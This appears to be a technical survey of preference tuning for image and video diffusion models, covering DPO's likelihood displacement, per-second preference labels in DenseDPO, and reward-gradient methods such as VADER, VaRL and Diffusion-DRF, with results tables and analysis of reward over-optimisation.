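The gap grows by $\eta\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the winner's error rises whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This can happen when the loser's gradient is larger and the clips are similar, so that their gradients point in similar directions.

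Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors are $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$. Their dot product is 2, $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1 and $\|g_l\|^2$ is 5, so a DPO step raises the winner's error by $\eta$ and the loser's by $3\eta$. The gap grows by $2\eta$, so the DPO loss falls even though the winner's error has risen.

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that preference-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 2,000 steps widened the gap between the errors on winners and losers, as intended, but tended to raise both errors. Automatic scores for the images improved early, then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

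In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in the 14-billion-parameter image-to-video version of Wan2.1. With plain DPO, the errors on winners and losers both rose sharply as the loss dropped abruptly. The model's VBench scores kept declining at later checkpoints, and its videos developed a grid-like blur. This happened even with LoRA. When they tuned all the weights, some runs collapsed into solid blue frames or constant flicker.

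Du and colleagues explain the rise with a geometric argument. In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all points are farther from a target than a good prediction is, so a prediction that moves freely will probably move away. But they treat an update as a random draw from the whole space, and a gradient step isn't random. The first-order calculation explains the effect without this assumption.

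### Limiting the loser's gradient

Fu and colleagues multiply the loser's gradient by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The winner's error then changes by $-\eta(\|g_w\|^2-\lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l)$, which isn't positive as long as

$$\lambda\le\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\!\cdot g_l}.$$

If the product in the denominator is zero or negative, raising the loser's error doesn't raise the winner's, and $\lambda$ can stay at 1. In the two-weight example, the limit on $\lambda$ is one half. At that value, the winner's error stays the same and the loser's rises by $0.5\eta$.

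Computing these gradients separately for every pair uses more memory and slows training, lengthening a step on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 183 to 314 seconds. Fu and colleagues therefore replace the gradients with the network's output errors (predicted noise minus true noise), which are already computed for the loss. Because these errors don't match the gradients exactly, the method multiplies the limit by $1-\mu$, with $\mu$ chosen by experiment. The approximation adds almost no time, but the guarantee that the winner won't get worse applies only to the exact version, and only for small steps.

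The results below are average scores on a common set of test prompts. ImageReward is another network that predicts human judgements of images.

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | −0.05 | 0.2290 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 0.2168 | 0.66 | 0.2228 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.17 | 0.2288 | 1.02 |
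| Diffusion-DPO with the limit | 0.2174 | 0.62 | 0.2308 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the limit helped a lot, but the result was only about as good as ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. This is probably because Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9 there, which reduces the limit to a tenth and leaves little of the loser's gradient. In the two-weight example, $\lambda$ would be 0.05. The winner's error would fall by $0.9\eta$ and the loser's by $1.75\eta$, so the model would improve on both clips but the gap would shrink. Fu and colleagues recommend lowering $\mu$ if the gap stops growing.

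SDXL is a better test because fine-tuning on the preferred images made it worse. The limited version of DPO did best on both scores for SDXL, though by a small margin. The largest model tested was Ovis-U1, an image generator and editor with 3.6 billion parameters. Plain DPO raised its HPSv2 score only from 0.2986 to 0.2997, while the limited version raised it to 0.3082. The experiments did not include video.

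A more theoretical remedy changes the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. The KL penalty belongs to a family of penalties that average a function $f$ of the ratio $u=p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference model's samples. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) shows that such a penalty can prevent displacement only if $f$ has its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more. Ordinary DPO doesn't meet this condition because it uses the KL penalty, for which $f(u)=u\log u$ has its minimum at about 0.37. The condition isn't known to be sufficient, and the theory describes the best possible solution rather than what happens during training.

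### Adding ordinary training on the winner

Du and colleagues add the pretraining loss on the winner to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reg-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma(z)+r\,\|v^w-v_\theta(x_t^w,t)\|^2\Big].$$

Here $z$ is the usual argument of the sigmoid, and $r$ sets the strength of the supervised term. DPO gives both gradients in a pair the same weight $w$, and the supervised term raises the winner's weight to $w+r$. The original idea was to keep $r$ constant so that the model would continue learning from the winner after $w$ became small.

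Their default instead sets $r$ equal to $w$, which makes the winner count twice as much as the loser. The update then points in the same direction as if the loser's gradient were halved ($\lambda = 0.5$ in Fu and colleagues' notation). The two remedies do almost the same thing, except that Fu and colleagues adjust the balance for each pair. In their image experiments, adjusting it per pair did slightly better than a fixed $\lambda$, with a PickScore of 0.2174 against 0.2158.

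To choose $r$, Du and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model with several values, some fixed and some proportional to $w$. With $r = 25$ or $r = w/5$, training was nearly as unstable as with plain DPO. With $r = 50$ or $r = w/2$, the quality of later checkpoints fluctuated but no longer fell. Training was smooth from about $r = w$ upwards, and above that level the policy became better than the reference model at denoising winners.

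At $r = w$, the weight $w$ fell only from about 125 to 90 during training, whereas under plain DPO it dropped to nearly zero. With their $\beta$ of 500, a weight of 90 means that the implicit classifier gives the winner a probability of roughly 64%. By DPO's own measure this model had learned the preferences poorly, but people liked its videos better:

| Task and test set | Video quality: Reg-DPO better / same / DPO better | Following the prompt: Reg-DPO better / same / DPO better |
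|---|---|---|
| Image to video, human activities | 262 / 104 / 129 | 193 / 189 / 113 |
| Image to video, varied subjects | 169 / 232 / 99 | 150 / 281 / 69 |
| Text to video, varied subjects | 172 / 205 / 123 | 181 / 255 / 64 |

Plain DPO also improved the model at first. On the human-activity clips, people preferred its videos to the untuned model's by 278 to 141. The supervised term is most useful to a developer who wants to keep training without monitoring for a drop in quality.

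The way Du and colleagues made their pairs may have worsened the instability. Every winner was real footage, and every loser was generated from the same caption and, for the image-to-video model, the same first frame. These pairs needed no labeling. They also paid annotators to judge 9,788 pairs, which took about ten days and yielded only 1,068 with both a clearly better clip and a high-quality winner. In a comparison of equal size, people preferred the model trained on real footage to the one trained on annotated pairs by 217 to 95.

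Real footage differs from generated video in many ways that viewers may not care about, such as camera noise and compression. A model can use any of these differences to tell the winner from the loser, so the loss can fall very quickly. Displacement in a large video model is well documented for pairs of real and generated video, but Du and colleagues didn't report the same measurements for pairs labelled by people.

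*MotionFlux* (2025) uses the same remedy on a rectified-flow model that generates motion from text, adding the winner's ordinary loss to keep that loss from rising. For image models, Jiang and colleagues suggest stopping DPO after a few iterations and exaggerating its effect during sampling. At each sampling step, they take the reference model's prediction and add a multiple of the difference between the tuned model's prediction and the reference model's. This avoids long training but requires running both models to make each image.

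### Pairs that the model has outgrown

A preference pair can also become less useful as the model changes, until it is no longer useful at all. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) describes this in a 30-billion-parameter video model from the Chinese company StepFun. The model generated several clips for each prompt from different starting noise, annotators rated them, and StepFun ran several rounds of DPO on the results. Because the clips came from StepFun's own model, the data was at first much closer to on-policy than the Flow-DPO dataset, which used clips from 12 generators.

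StepFun's preference training improved visual quality, but the gains levelled off once the model could easily distinguish the preferred videos from the rejected ones. StepFun suggests this happened because the pairs came from earlier versions of the model. Many of the rejected videos had distortions that the current version rarely produced, so training the model to avoid them had little effect.

The sigmoid may also have contributed. When the classifier already ranks a pair correctly with high confidence, the pair's weight is close to zero, even if the model could still learn from it. A developer could separate the two explanations by replacing the reference model with a copy of the current policy, which would reset every $z$ to zero and restore every pair's starting weight. If the model still didn't improve, the pairs would be the problem.

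Replacing the reference model during training can let the policy drift too far from the original model. When Kang and colleagues updated the reference every 32 training steps on an image model, the model soon lost the ability to make plausible images. Each update allowed the policy to drift a little further, and the reference drifted with it. To prevent this, they compared the reference model's denoising error with the original model's on a few preferred samples, and stopped updating the reference when the difference passed a threshold.

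StepFun also found that a $\beta$ like Diffusion-DPO's 5,000 made training slow. Because $\beta$ multiplies the gradient, such a large value required gradient clipping and a learning rate of about $10^{-8}$. The model learned much faster after the team lowered $\beta$ and raised the learning rate. But a lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference, so stale pairs and displacement are more likely to matter.

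To address the stale pairs, StepFun proposed training a reward model on the annotators' ratings. During DPO, the current video model would generate new clips for the reward model to score and rank. Annotators would periodically judge newer clips to keep the reward model up to date. OnlineVPO, a video method from December 2024, also uses clips from the current model and an automatic video scorer for preference training. Du and colleagues note that OnlineVPO's scorer combines several quality measures into one number and works mainly for short videos.

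*Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) argues that DPO inherently assumes its preference pairs match the model's current output. DPO's derivation doesn't require this, although Lai and colleagues also recommend using pairs from models close to the one being trained.

Fresh preference pairs require rollouts and a reward model, both of which DPO was supposed to avoid. Generating the clips uses up most of the compute that DPO saves, and a person or model must also judge them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the same point about language models, where consulting a judge during training can add a lot of computing and annotation. A developer who is willing to do this work has everything a policy-gradient method needs and no longer has a practical reason to prefer DPO's loss.

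One compromise is to generate a single batch of clips before each round of training and mix it with older pairs, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) combines online, half-online and offline stages for video models, and trains only at the noise levels the sampler uses during generation.

Importance weighting reuses the old clips instead of generating new rollouts. It weights each clip by the same kind of probability ratio that DDPO uses for old rollouts, so clips that the current model would rarely make count for less. For video, most of these weights become practically zero, as they do in DDPO. Averaging or clipping the weights makes training possible again, but they then no longer properly correct for the age of the data. Weighting also can't train the model against faults that developed after the old clips were made, because those clips don't contain them.

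### Annotators prefer clips with little motion

Even with fresh pairs and a stable loss, a model can only learn the preferences expressed in its labels. *DenseDPO* (2025), by Wu, Kag and colleagues at Snap, found that people comparing generated videos favour clips with little motion. Current generators are good at slow, clean shots but often distort limbs or flicker when something moves fast. When two clips are made from different starting noise, one may therefore be nearly still but clean, while the other has the requested movement but a deformed arm, and annotators usually choose the clean one.

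DPO then teaches the model to favor stillness. Wu and colleagues collected preference labels on 30,000 pairs of five-second clips, removed the ties, and used the remaining pairs, about 10,000, to tune Snap's rectified-flow video model with Flow-DPO. They tested it on MotionBench, their set of 419 prompts that call for human action. The model's score on dynamic degree, VBench's measure of movement, fell from 83.69 to 72.55, while visual quality, consistency over time and fit with the prompt all improved.

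Earlier experiments with two open video models, CogVideoX and VideoCrafter-v2, reportedly showed the same drop in motion. Several groups have therefore observed this failure directly in video models.

The reduced motion comes from the preference labels rather than the DPO loss, which can teach a model to generate more movement if the clips with good motion win. When Du and colleagues used real footage with plenty of movement as the winners, plain DPO raised the dynamic degree of Wan2.1's text-to-video model from 34.2 to 49.6. Reg-DPO raised it only to 40.6, so its supervised term removed more than half of the gain. *TeleBoost* (2026) describes DPO as a way to make a video generator unlearn static frames and lifeless "zombie" motion.

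### Pairs with matched motion

Wu and colleagues' first repair was to compare clips with the same motion. They take a real video $x$ and mix it with noise to a level $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, twice, with different noise each time:

$$x_\eta^{a}=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^{a},\qquad x_\eta^{b}=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^{b}.$$

The generator then denoises both from that level down to zero. Because a model determines layout and large movements at high noise, both clips keep the movement of the real video and differ mostly in details, such as whether a hand has the right number of fingers. The generator also skips the highest noise levels, so each clip needs only about 65% to 80% of the usual steps.

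Both clips in a pair must start from the same $\eta$. When Wu and colleagues used different values, the clip that kept more of the real video usually won. The DPO loss then fell very quickly, but the videos didn't improve. The model had probably learned to detect traces of $\eta$ instead of the artefacts that people noticed, much as it could learn to detect camera noise in real footage.

StructuralDPO, which trains on matched pairs, preserved most of the motion, but its videos scored lower on visual quality and fit with the prompt than those from ordinary DPO. Two reasons are that matched pairs contain less variety and raise the risk of likelihood displacement.

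DPO can make a model worse at generating parts of a video that were already good. Suppose two clips show almost the same street, close to the real footage in both, but a pedestrian's face is distorted in one. DPO pulls the model towards the winner's street and pushes it away from the loser's. These effects should nearly cancel, but the strength of each depends on the size of the model's error, and the distorted face may make the model slightly worse at denoising everything around it. If the error on the street is 0.30 in the winner and 0.32 in the loser, the push away from the street is stronger than the pull towards it.

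Wu and colleagues tested part of this on FLUX, an image generator that also predicts velocity. They took 5,195 real images and blurred a patch covering about 6% of each image's latent. Using the same noise for the clean and blurred versions, they measured the model's error outside the patch. The error was higher in the blurred version, and the difference grew with more blur. This confirms that the imbalance exists in an image model, but they didn't train the model to measure how much damage it would do.

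### A label for every second

The full DenseDPO method keeps the matched pairs, and annotators compare the two clips in each pair one second at a time. Both clips follow the same movement, so each second of one corresponds to the same second of the other. For each second, annotators can prefer either clip or call it a tie.

For second $f$, let $l_f$ be $+1$ if clip $a$ is better, $-1$ if clip $b$ is better and 0 for a tie. Let $d_f^a$ be the policy's error on that second of clip $a$ minus the reference model's error. The loss is

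$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_f l_f\,\big(d_f^{a}-d_f^{b}\big)\Big).$$

If clip $a$ is better for three seconds and clip $b$ for two, ordinary DPO would train the model to imitate all five seconds of $a$, including the two that people liked less. DenseDPO trains it toward $b$ for those two seconds. In more than 60% of Wu and colleagues' pairs, each clip was better for some seconds. Tied seconds drop out of the loss, which also removes part of the imbalance in shared areas, but the loss still includes the identical street in any second that has a winner.

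Labelling 10,000 pairs this way took about as long as giving 30,000 pairs a single label each. More than 80% of the 10,000 pairs had a clear winner in at least one second, whereas only about a third of the pairs with whole-clip labels had a clear winner. The first three result columns show VisionReward's scores on VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts with difficult motion, and the last two show dynamic degree.

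| Training | Fit with prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Motion, VideoJAM-bench | Motion, MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 84.16 | 83.69 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 80.25 | 72.55 |
| Matched pairs, one label | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 84.69 | 79.95 |
| Matched pairs, a label per second | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 85.38 | 84.73 |

When trained on labels for each second of video, the model kept its motion and matched ordinary DPO on everything else, using a third as many labelled pairs. On the same 128 prompts, human raters also saw much more movement in its videos than in the ordinary DPO model's, and rated the two about equally otherwise.

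Per-second labels improved training because they identified which seconds were better, not because annotators judge more carefully when they look at one second at a time. When Wu and colleagues combined the labels for each pair into a single verdict by majority vote and trained on that, the result was almost the same as with ordinary whole-clip labels.

Automatic judges also do better with shorter comparisons. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model from 2025, agreed with people on 70% of one-second comparisons but only 53% of five-second ones, barely better than guessing. When it judged each second separately and took a majority vote, its agreement with people on five-second clips rose to 71%. VisionReward and VideoReward, both trained for this task, reached 62% and 60%. Training on o3's labels gave a visual quality score of 0.368, close to the 0.376 from human labels, but used 5.5 times as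 many videos.

DenseDPO changes what the loss compares, but the loss still depends only on differences between errors, so displacement can still occur. Wu and colleagues report that training was unstable and prone to reward hacking when they tuned the whole model, so they had to use LoRA and stop early, as Liu and colleagues did.

### Winners that are worse at something

The conflict between motion and cleanness is one case of a more general problem. A clip can have better visual quality than the other clip in its pair but match the prompt less closely, and a single label preferring it trains the model to imitate both its strength and its weakness.

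VideoDPO, also from December 2024, combines visual quality and fit with the prompt into one score, which it uses to choose pairs and weight them in the loss. Weighting can reduce the influence of conflicting pairs, in which each clip is better on one measure. Suppose clip A scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for fit, and clip B scores 0.6 for both. Their totals, 1.3 and 1.2, differ by 0.1. If A had also beaten B on fit, the difference would have been more than 0.3, so a weight that grows with the difference would give such a pair more influence.

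But a weight changes only how much the model learns from a pair. If B's quality were 0.3, its total would be 0.9, and the pair would get a large weight even though training on it would still teach the model to ignore the prompt. Weighting also can't restore a property that the score leaves out or undervalues, and Wu and colleagues found a loss of motion in VideoDPO's own results on VideoCrafter-v2, among others.

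A stricter option is to use only pairs whose winner is at least as good on every measure, but this discards many labels. Matched pairs avoid the conflict by holding one quality fixed. Wu and colleagues suggest extending this to the prompt by generating one clip from the original wording and another from a slightly altered version. The first clip will usually fit the original prompt better, so no one has to label the pair.

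Training a reward model on overall preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the model learns the bias in the labels. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated videos and made a frozen copy of each by repeating a single frame for five seconds. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher than the original about 70% of the time. It weights its separate scores to fit people's overall choices, in which movement counts against a video. VideoReward, which averages its three scores, rated the frozen copy higher less than 21% of the time.

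## The case for following the gradient of the reward

DenseDPO's labels show which clip is better in each second, but not what makes that second better. The gradient of a reward model is far more specific, giving the rate at which the score changes with each colour value in every frame. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) argues that video training should use this gradient, because policy gradients and DPO both reduce the feedback on a whole video to a single value.

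Having the gradient should matter more for larger videos. Suppose the score is a linear function of $D$ numbers, and a method without the gradient estimates it by adding random noise to all of them and measuring the change in score. The direction estimated from one try has a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ with the true gradient. This is 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.0007 for the 2.1 million in the Wan2.1 latent. Averaging about $D$ tries reduces the angle to 45 degrees. Real training is easier than this because the numbers depend on shared network weights. But when Prabhudesai and his co-authors trained at increasing resolutions, the gap between their gradient method and DDPO after 100 updates still widened.

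The argument fits DPO less well. Each preference label is a single bit, but the update changes the prediction for every number in the latent, towards the winning clip's content and away from the losing clip's. However, DPO can't separate the qualities people liked from everything else in the winning clip using only one pair.

### Passing the gradient back through sampling

ReFL and DRaFT brought training on the reward's gradient to image diffusion models in 2023. Both generate a sample, decode and score it, and backpropagate the score through the reward model and decoder into the generator's weights.

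Write $x_k$ for the latent with $k$ sampling steps still to go, so that Euler's method computes $x_{k-1} = x_k - h_k\,v_\theta(x_k,t_k)$ with step size $h_k$. Let $a_k$ be the derivative of the final score with respect to $x_k$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, r=-\sum_{k=1}^{N}h_k\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_k,t_k)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}a_{k-1},\qquad a_k=\left(I-h_k\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_k,t_k)}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top}a_{k-1}.$$

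Each step contributes one term. The term for an early step requires differentiating through all the later ones.

DRaFT keeps only the gradient terms for the last $K$ sampling steps. ReFL stops sampling at a noise level $t$ late in the process and estimates the clean sample in one step, $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$. It then computes the reward on this estimate, so the gradient passes through only one network call.

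Backpropagating through fewer sampling steps saves a lot of compute. If a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, and the developer recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, the full gradient of a 50-step sample adds the equivalent of about 150 forward passes to the 50 used for sampling. A gradient through the last step alone adds about three. *VaRL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that backpropagating through fewer steps also prevents the gradient from exploding.

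DRaFT drops the terms from the early steps, where the model determines layout, the number of objects and large movements. The last of 50 equal steps begins at $t = 0.02$, when little except fine detail can still change.

ReFL's error comes from scoring a one-step guess of the finished video. Suppose a video is a single number, equally likely to be −1 or +1. From pure noise, the best one-step guess is 0, which the model never produces. A reward of $x^2$ would give that guess a score of 0 and every finished video a score of 1. ReFL therefore has to work at late denoising steps, where the guess is accurate but the video's structure is already fixed. Guo and colleagues warn that raising the score through such a shortcut doesn't guarantee better results from full sampling.

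The image results they collected from earlier papers fit this account. On the counting part of GenEval, which tests whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, the untuned FLUX model scored 66.9, ReFL 69.1 and a version of DRaFT 74.1. MixGRPO, a policy-gradient method, scored 80.0. Yet the two truncated methods, ReFL and the DRaFT version, beat MixGRPO on HPSv2.1, a score for general image preference.

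### VADER

In July 2024, Prabhudesai and his co-authors introduced VADER, which applied truncated gradients to several open video generators. They trained a LoRA, stored the frozen weights at half precision and recomputed intermediate results during the backward pass. They also decoded only a random subset of frames and passed the gradient through one denoising step. Their experiments took an average of 12 hours on two 48 GB GPUs, and their code can run on one 16 GB GPU.

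Although the gradient entered only at the last step, the tuned models changed more than texture. After tuning, a fox wore the red hat that its prompt had asked for and that had previously been missing. A model tuned with a reward based on an object detector learned to replace books with other objects. Because the same weights act at every noise level, an update at the last step can also change what happens at earlier steps, but the truncated gradient does not control whether that change is an improvement.

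The researchers also adapted DDPO and Diffusion-DPO to video, using the reward model to label the preference pairs for DPO. They report that VADER began to converge within 12 GPU-hours, while the other two barely improved. VADER also reached much higher rewards for the same number of reward queries. The table shows average rewards after training. The aesthetic score runs from 1 to 10, and the action score is the probability that a video classifier assigns to the requested action.

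| Training | Aesthetic score, training prompts | Aesthetic score, new prompts | HPSv2, new prompts | Action score, training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| DDPO | 4.63 | 4.52 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 4.71 | 4.41 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| VADER | 7.31 | 7.12 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

Every column reports the same reward that the models trained on, so the comparison shows that VADER raises a chosen score much faster than the other two, but not that its videos are better. The human study compared VADER only with the untuned ModelScope generator. Raters preferred VADER's video quality in 79 of 100 comparisons and its fit with the prompt in 61.

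The DDPO baseline also did much worse here than in Ding and colleagues' experiments, where it matched their gradient method on one of two rewards. Their generator used only four sampling steps, so DDPO had far fewer steps across which to assign credit for the reward.

### Scoring latents instead of frames

A small reward model that reads latents saves the memory needed for the decoder and a large scorer, but it has to be trained first. Ding and colleagues train theirs to minimise

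$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(\text{Dec}(x_0))-r_\phi(x_0)\big)^2\big],$$

where $r$ is the original scorer, $\text{Dec}$ is the decoder and $r_\phi$ is a small network. They update $r_\phi$ and the generator in turn, on both real clips and the generator's current output, so that its scores stay accurate as the generator changes.

Adding this latent reward to the distilled generator raised its VBench total from 80.65 to 82.57, but clips for the same prompt became less varied, with a diversity measure falling from 2.14 to 1.98. The final model beat the original 50-step generator by 2.3 points on VBench, but people preferred it in only 51.1% of comparisons.

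Flow-NRG, from Liu and colleagues, uses a latent reward without training the generator at all. It aims to sample from the reference model's distribution multiplied by $e^{w r}$, where $w$ sets the strength of the steering. For rectified flow, the velocity depends on the gradient of the log-density of noisy samples:

$$v(x_t)=-\frac{x_t+t\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)}{1-t}.$$

Multiplying the density by $e^{wr}$ adds $w\nabla r$ to that gradient, so the corrected velocity is

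$$\tilde{v}(x_t)=v(x_t)-w\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla_{x_t} r(x_t,t,y).$$

The sampler subtracts the velocity, so the correction moves the latent towards higher scores. The factor $t/(1-t)$ is 9 at $t = 0.9$ and 0.11 at $t = 0.1$, so the correction is strongest while the video is still taking shape. The factor is infinite at pure noise ($t = 1$), so Flow-NRG skips the correction there.

The correction requires a reward model that can score noisy latents. Liu and his co-authors build one from the first few layers of the video generator. They train it on preference pairs with the same noise added to both clips, assuming that the noise doesn't change which clip is better. With motion quality as the only goal, steering with this model beat unsteered sampling in 74.6% of comparisons on their harder prompts. Steering with a reward model trained only on clean latents did worse than unsteered sampling,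 winning 38.6%. They also tried scoring a one-step guess of the clean video, as ReFL does, and got unusable videos.

Users can weight the goals differently for each clip. With weights of 0.1 for visual quality, 0.1 for motion and 0.8 for text alignment, steered clips won 66.5%, 63.7% and 60.9% of comparisons on those measures, respectively. The comparisons used VideoReward's scores, so these figures have the same weakness as VADER's.

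Flow-NRG also isn't guaranteed to sample exactly from the intended distribution. That would require the reward model's score for a noisy latent to reflect the average of $e^{wr}$ over all the clean videos that could have produced it. Training on noisy pairs doesn't ensure this, and Liu and his co-authors say it is unclear how closely the assumption holds. The method also has to compute a reward gradient at nearly every sampling step for every video, whereas a tuned generator needs no reward model once training ends.

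*Euphonium* (Zhong, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of gradient only during training, to steer GRPO rollouts towards high scores. The paper reports that training converged 1.66 times faster, and the finished generator runs without the reward model.

### A frozen vision-language model as the judge

*Diffusion-DRF* (Wang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) doesn't train a reward model. Its judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an off-the-shelf model that answers questions about images and video. A language model splits each prompt into specific points, such as the number of objects or the camera movement, and Diffusion-DRF queries the judge about each one. For questions about physical plausibility and visual quality, the judge also receives frames from a real video with the same caption.

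The judge's answers about the real video serve as targets. The loss for one question is

$$-\sum_j\log V(a_j\mid \text{generated video},\,q,\,\text{real video},\,a_{<j}),$$

where $V$ is the probability that the judge gives to each successive word $a_j$ of the target answer. If the target is "Yes" and its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the loss for that word falls from 0.51 to 0.11. The gradient of this loss passes back through ten frames, a lightweight decoder and the last three of 25 denoising steps.

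Wang and his co-authors tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 on 32 GPUs, using 49-frame clips at 288 × 512 pixels. They tested it on VBench-2.0, a newer benchmark with 1,013 prompts. Its overall score is the average of five category scores, three of which appear below. Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO for rectified-flow models.

| Training | Overall | Creativity | Controllability | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
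| None | 52.99 | 53.79 | 26.59 | 48.40 |
| Flow-DPO | 49.27 | 41.77 | 27.76 | 54.78 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50.64 | 44.71 | 25.48 | 54.37 |
| Gradient of PickScore | 49.62 | 35.97 | 23.88 | 51.13 |
| Gradient of VideoReward | 52.84 | 49.87 | 27.41 | 52.66 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 55.38 | 54.58 | 27.98 | 56.85 |

Diffusion-DRF scores 4.74 points above Flow-GRPO but only 2.39 above the untuned model, which also beats Flow-GRPO. The comparison with Flow-GRPO also changes several things at once, because that run trained only a LoRA and used a different judge. The two rows above Diffusion-DRF are more informative because they use the same training method with other reward models. Both scored below the untuned model, so having a gradient was not enough, and Diffusion-DRF's advantage came from its judge.

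The experiments also measured how much the memory-saving shortcuts lower the scores. After 2,000 updates, the average of the five scores was 53.2 with a gradient through one step, 54.4 with two and 55.4 with three. The one-step result was barely better than no tuning. The number of frames given to the judge mattered even more. With two, four or six frames, the tuned model scored below the untuned one, and with eight it scored only slightly higher. Two frames contain little information about the physics of a clip.

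### A learned shortcut to the final video

VaRL, a November 2026 method from Guo and colleagues at ByteDance and several universities, keeps the gradient path short without using ReFL's rough estimate. In each round, a frozen copy of the current policy generates complete videos, and a second network, the student, learns to predict the final latent from an intermediate one in a single step. The student's target is $(x_t - x_0)/t$, the average velocity over the rest of the path.

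To update the policy, VaRL takes one ordinary denoising step from $t$ to $s$ and lets the student jump to the end:

$$x_s=x_t-(t-s)\,v_\theta(x_t,t),\qquad \hat{x}_0=x_s-s\,F_\phi(x_s,s).$$

VaRL then decodes and scores $\hat{x}_0$ and passes the gradient back through the student into that one step. This approximates the step's term in the full sum by replacing the derivative through all the later steps with the student's derivative. VaRL can therefore train the early, high-noise steps that ReFL and DRaFT leave out.

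For this to work, the student's derivative must be correct as well as its endpoint. Guo et al. prove that the error in the gradient is at most of order $\epsilon_0+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{loc}}}$, where $\epsilon_0$ is the endpoint error at the latent itself and $\epsilon_{\text{loc}}$ is the largest error in a small region around it. Because of the square root, reducing the local error by a factor of 100 reduces that part of the bound only by a factor of ten. The proof assumes that the functions are smooth and that the frozen copy matches the current policy.

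The VaRL experiments used the 14-billion-parameter Wan model, with 81-frame clips at 480 × 832 pixels. The reward model, trained on ByteDance's own annotations, scores lighting, texture, prompt following, and the stability and vividness of motion. Fifteen raters compared clips for 20 prompts, giving 300 judgements per comparison. The figures below are wins minus losses as a share of all judgements.

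| Comparison | Aesthetic quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| VaRL against the untuned model | +44.3% | +33.3% |
| VaRL against a ReFL-style method | +30.3% | +20.7% |

Unlike VADER's human study, VaRL's covered motion and included another tuned model, but its 20 prompts are too few to show how VaRL handles unusual requests. Averaging the final policy's weights with the student's produced a model that needed eight steps instead of 20 and still beat the ReFL-style method on both measures.

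Unlike ReFL, VaRL can train the student only on complete rollouts, and with guidance each rollout takes 40 network calls before the update begins. But VaRL limits memory use by running the reward model, decoder, student and policy one at a time during the backward pass and, for video, decoding at most five frames. In the image experiments, this made room for a judge with 26 billion parameters. Wang and his co-authors couldn't fit even a 14-billion-parameter judge into Diffusion-DRF with a reasonable number of frames and steps.

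### Is a reward with a gradient easier to exploit?

Liu and his co-authors say VideoReward is at risk of reward hacking because it is differentiable. The same arithmetic that makes gradients efficient supports their concern. Suppose all 97 million colour values in a Wan2.1 clip affect the score equally strongly, some upwards and some downwards. Changing each value slightly in its favourable direction raises the score nearly 10,000 times as much as random changes of the same size typically do, and a viewer might not notice the difference. A generator produces every clip with the same weights, so it can't set each clip's pixels freely, but it can learn textures or colours that a reward model overrates.

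In experiments by Ding and colleagues, over-optimisation sometimes appeared within a few hundred updates. When they used VBench's measure of movement as the reward, the score rose to 0.97, compared with an average of 0.75 for the training videos, but the clips filled with flowing noise. Lowering the learning rate mostly delayed the problem. They recommend broad preference scores over narrow metrics, though they noticed that PickScore, a broad score, tended to make motion worse.

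Prabhudesai and his co-authors truncate the gradient partly to prevent over-optimisation. They recognised that a reward for single frames could favour a video of identical frames. They didn't see this happen and credit the generator's pretraining, but they don't report a measurement of movement. Truncation may also be a weak safeguard, because the last denoising steps control fine texture, where training can make changes that affect the score but that viewers don't notice.

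Wang and his co-authors blame the reward models instead. They suggest that training a general model to output preference scores narrows its understanding of video, so that it starts rewarding superficial cues. In their longer runs, training with PickScore or VideoReward led to washed-out detail and severe artefacts by about 4,000 updates, while Diffusion-DRF levelled off without collapsing. But their own judge was also exploitable. When they asked it only about the prompt and physics, the generator learned to produce blurry videos with fewer visible mistakes, and VBench's imaging score fell from 60.9 to 57.2. Adding the visual-quality questions brought the score back to 60.6. This fixed a weakness they had already found, but a judge may have others that its questions don't cover.

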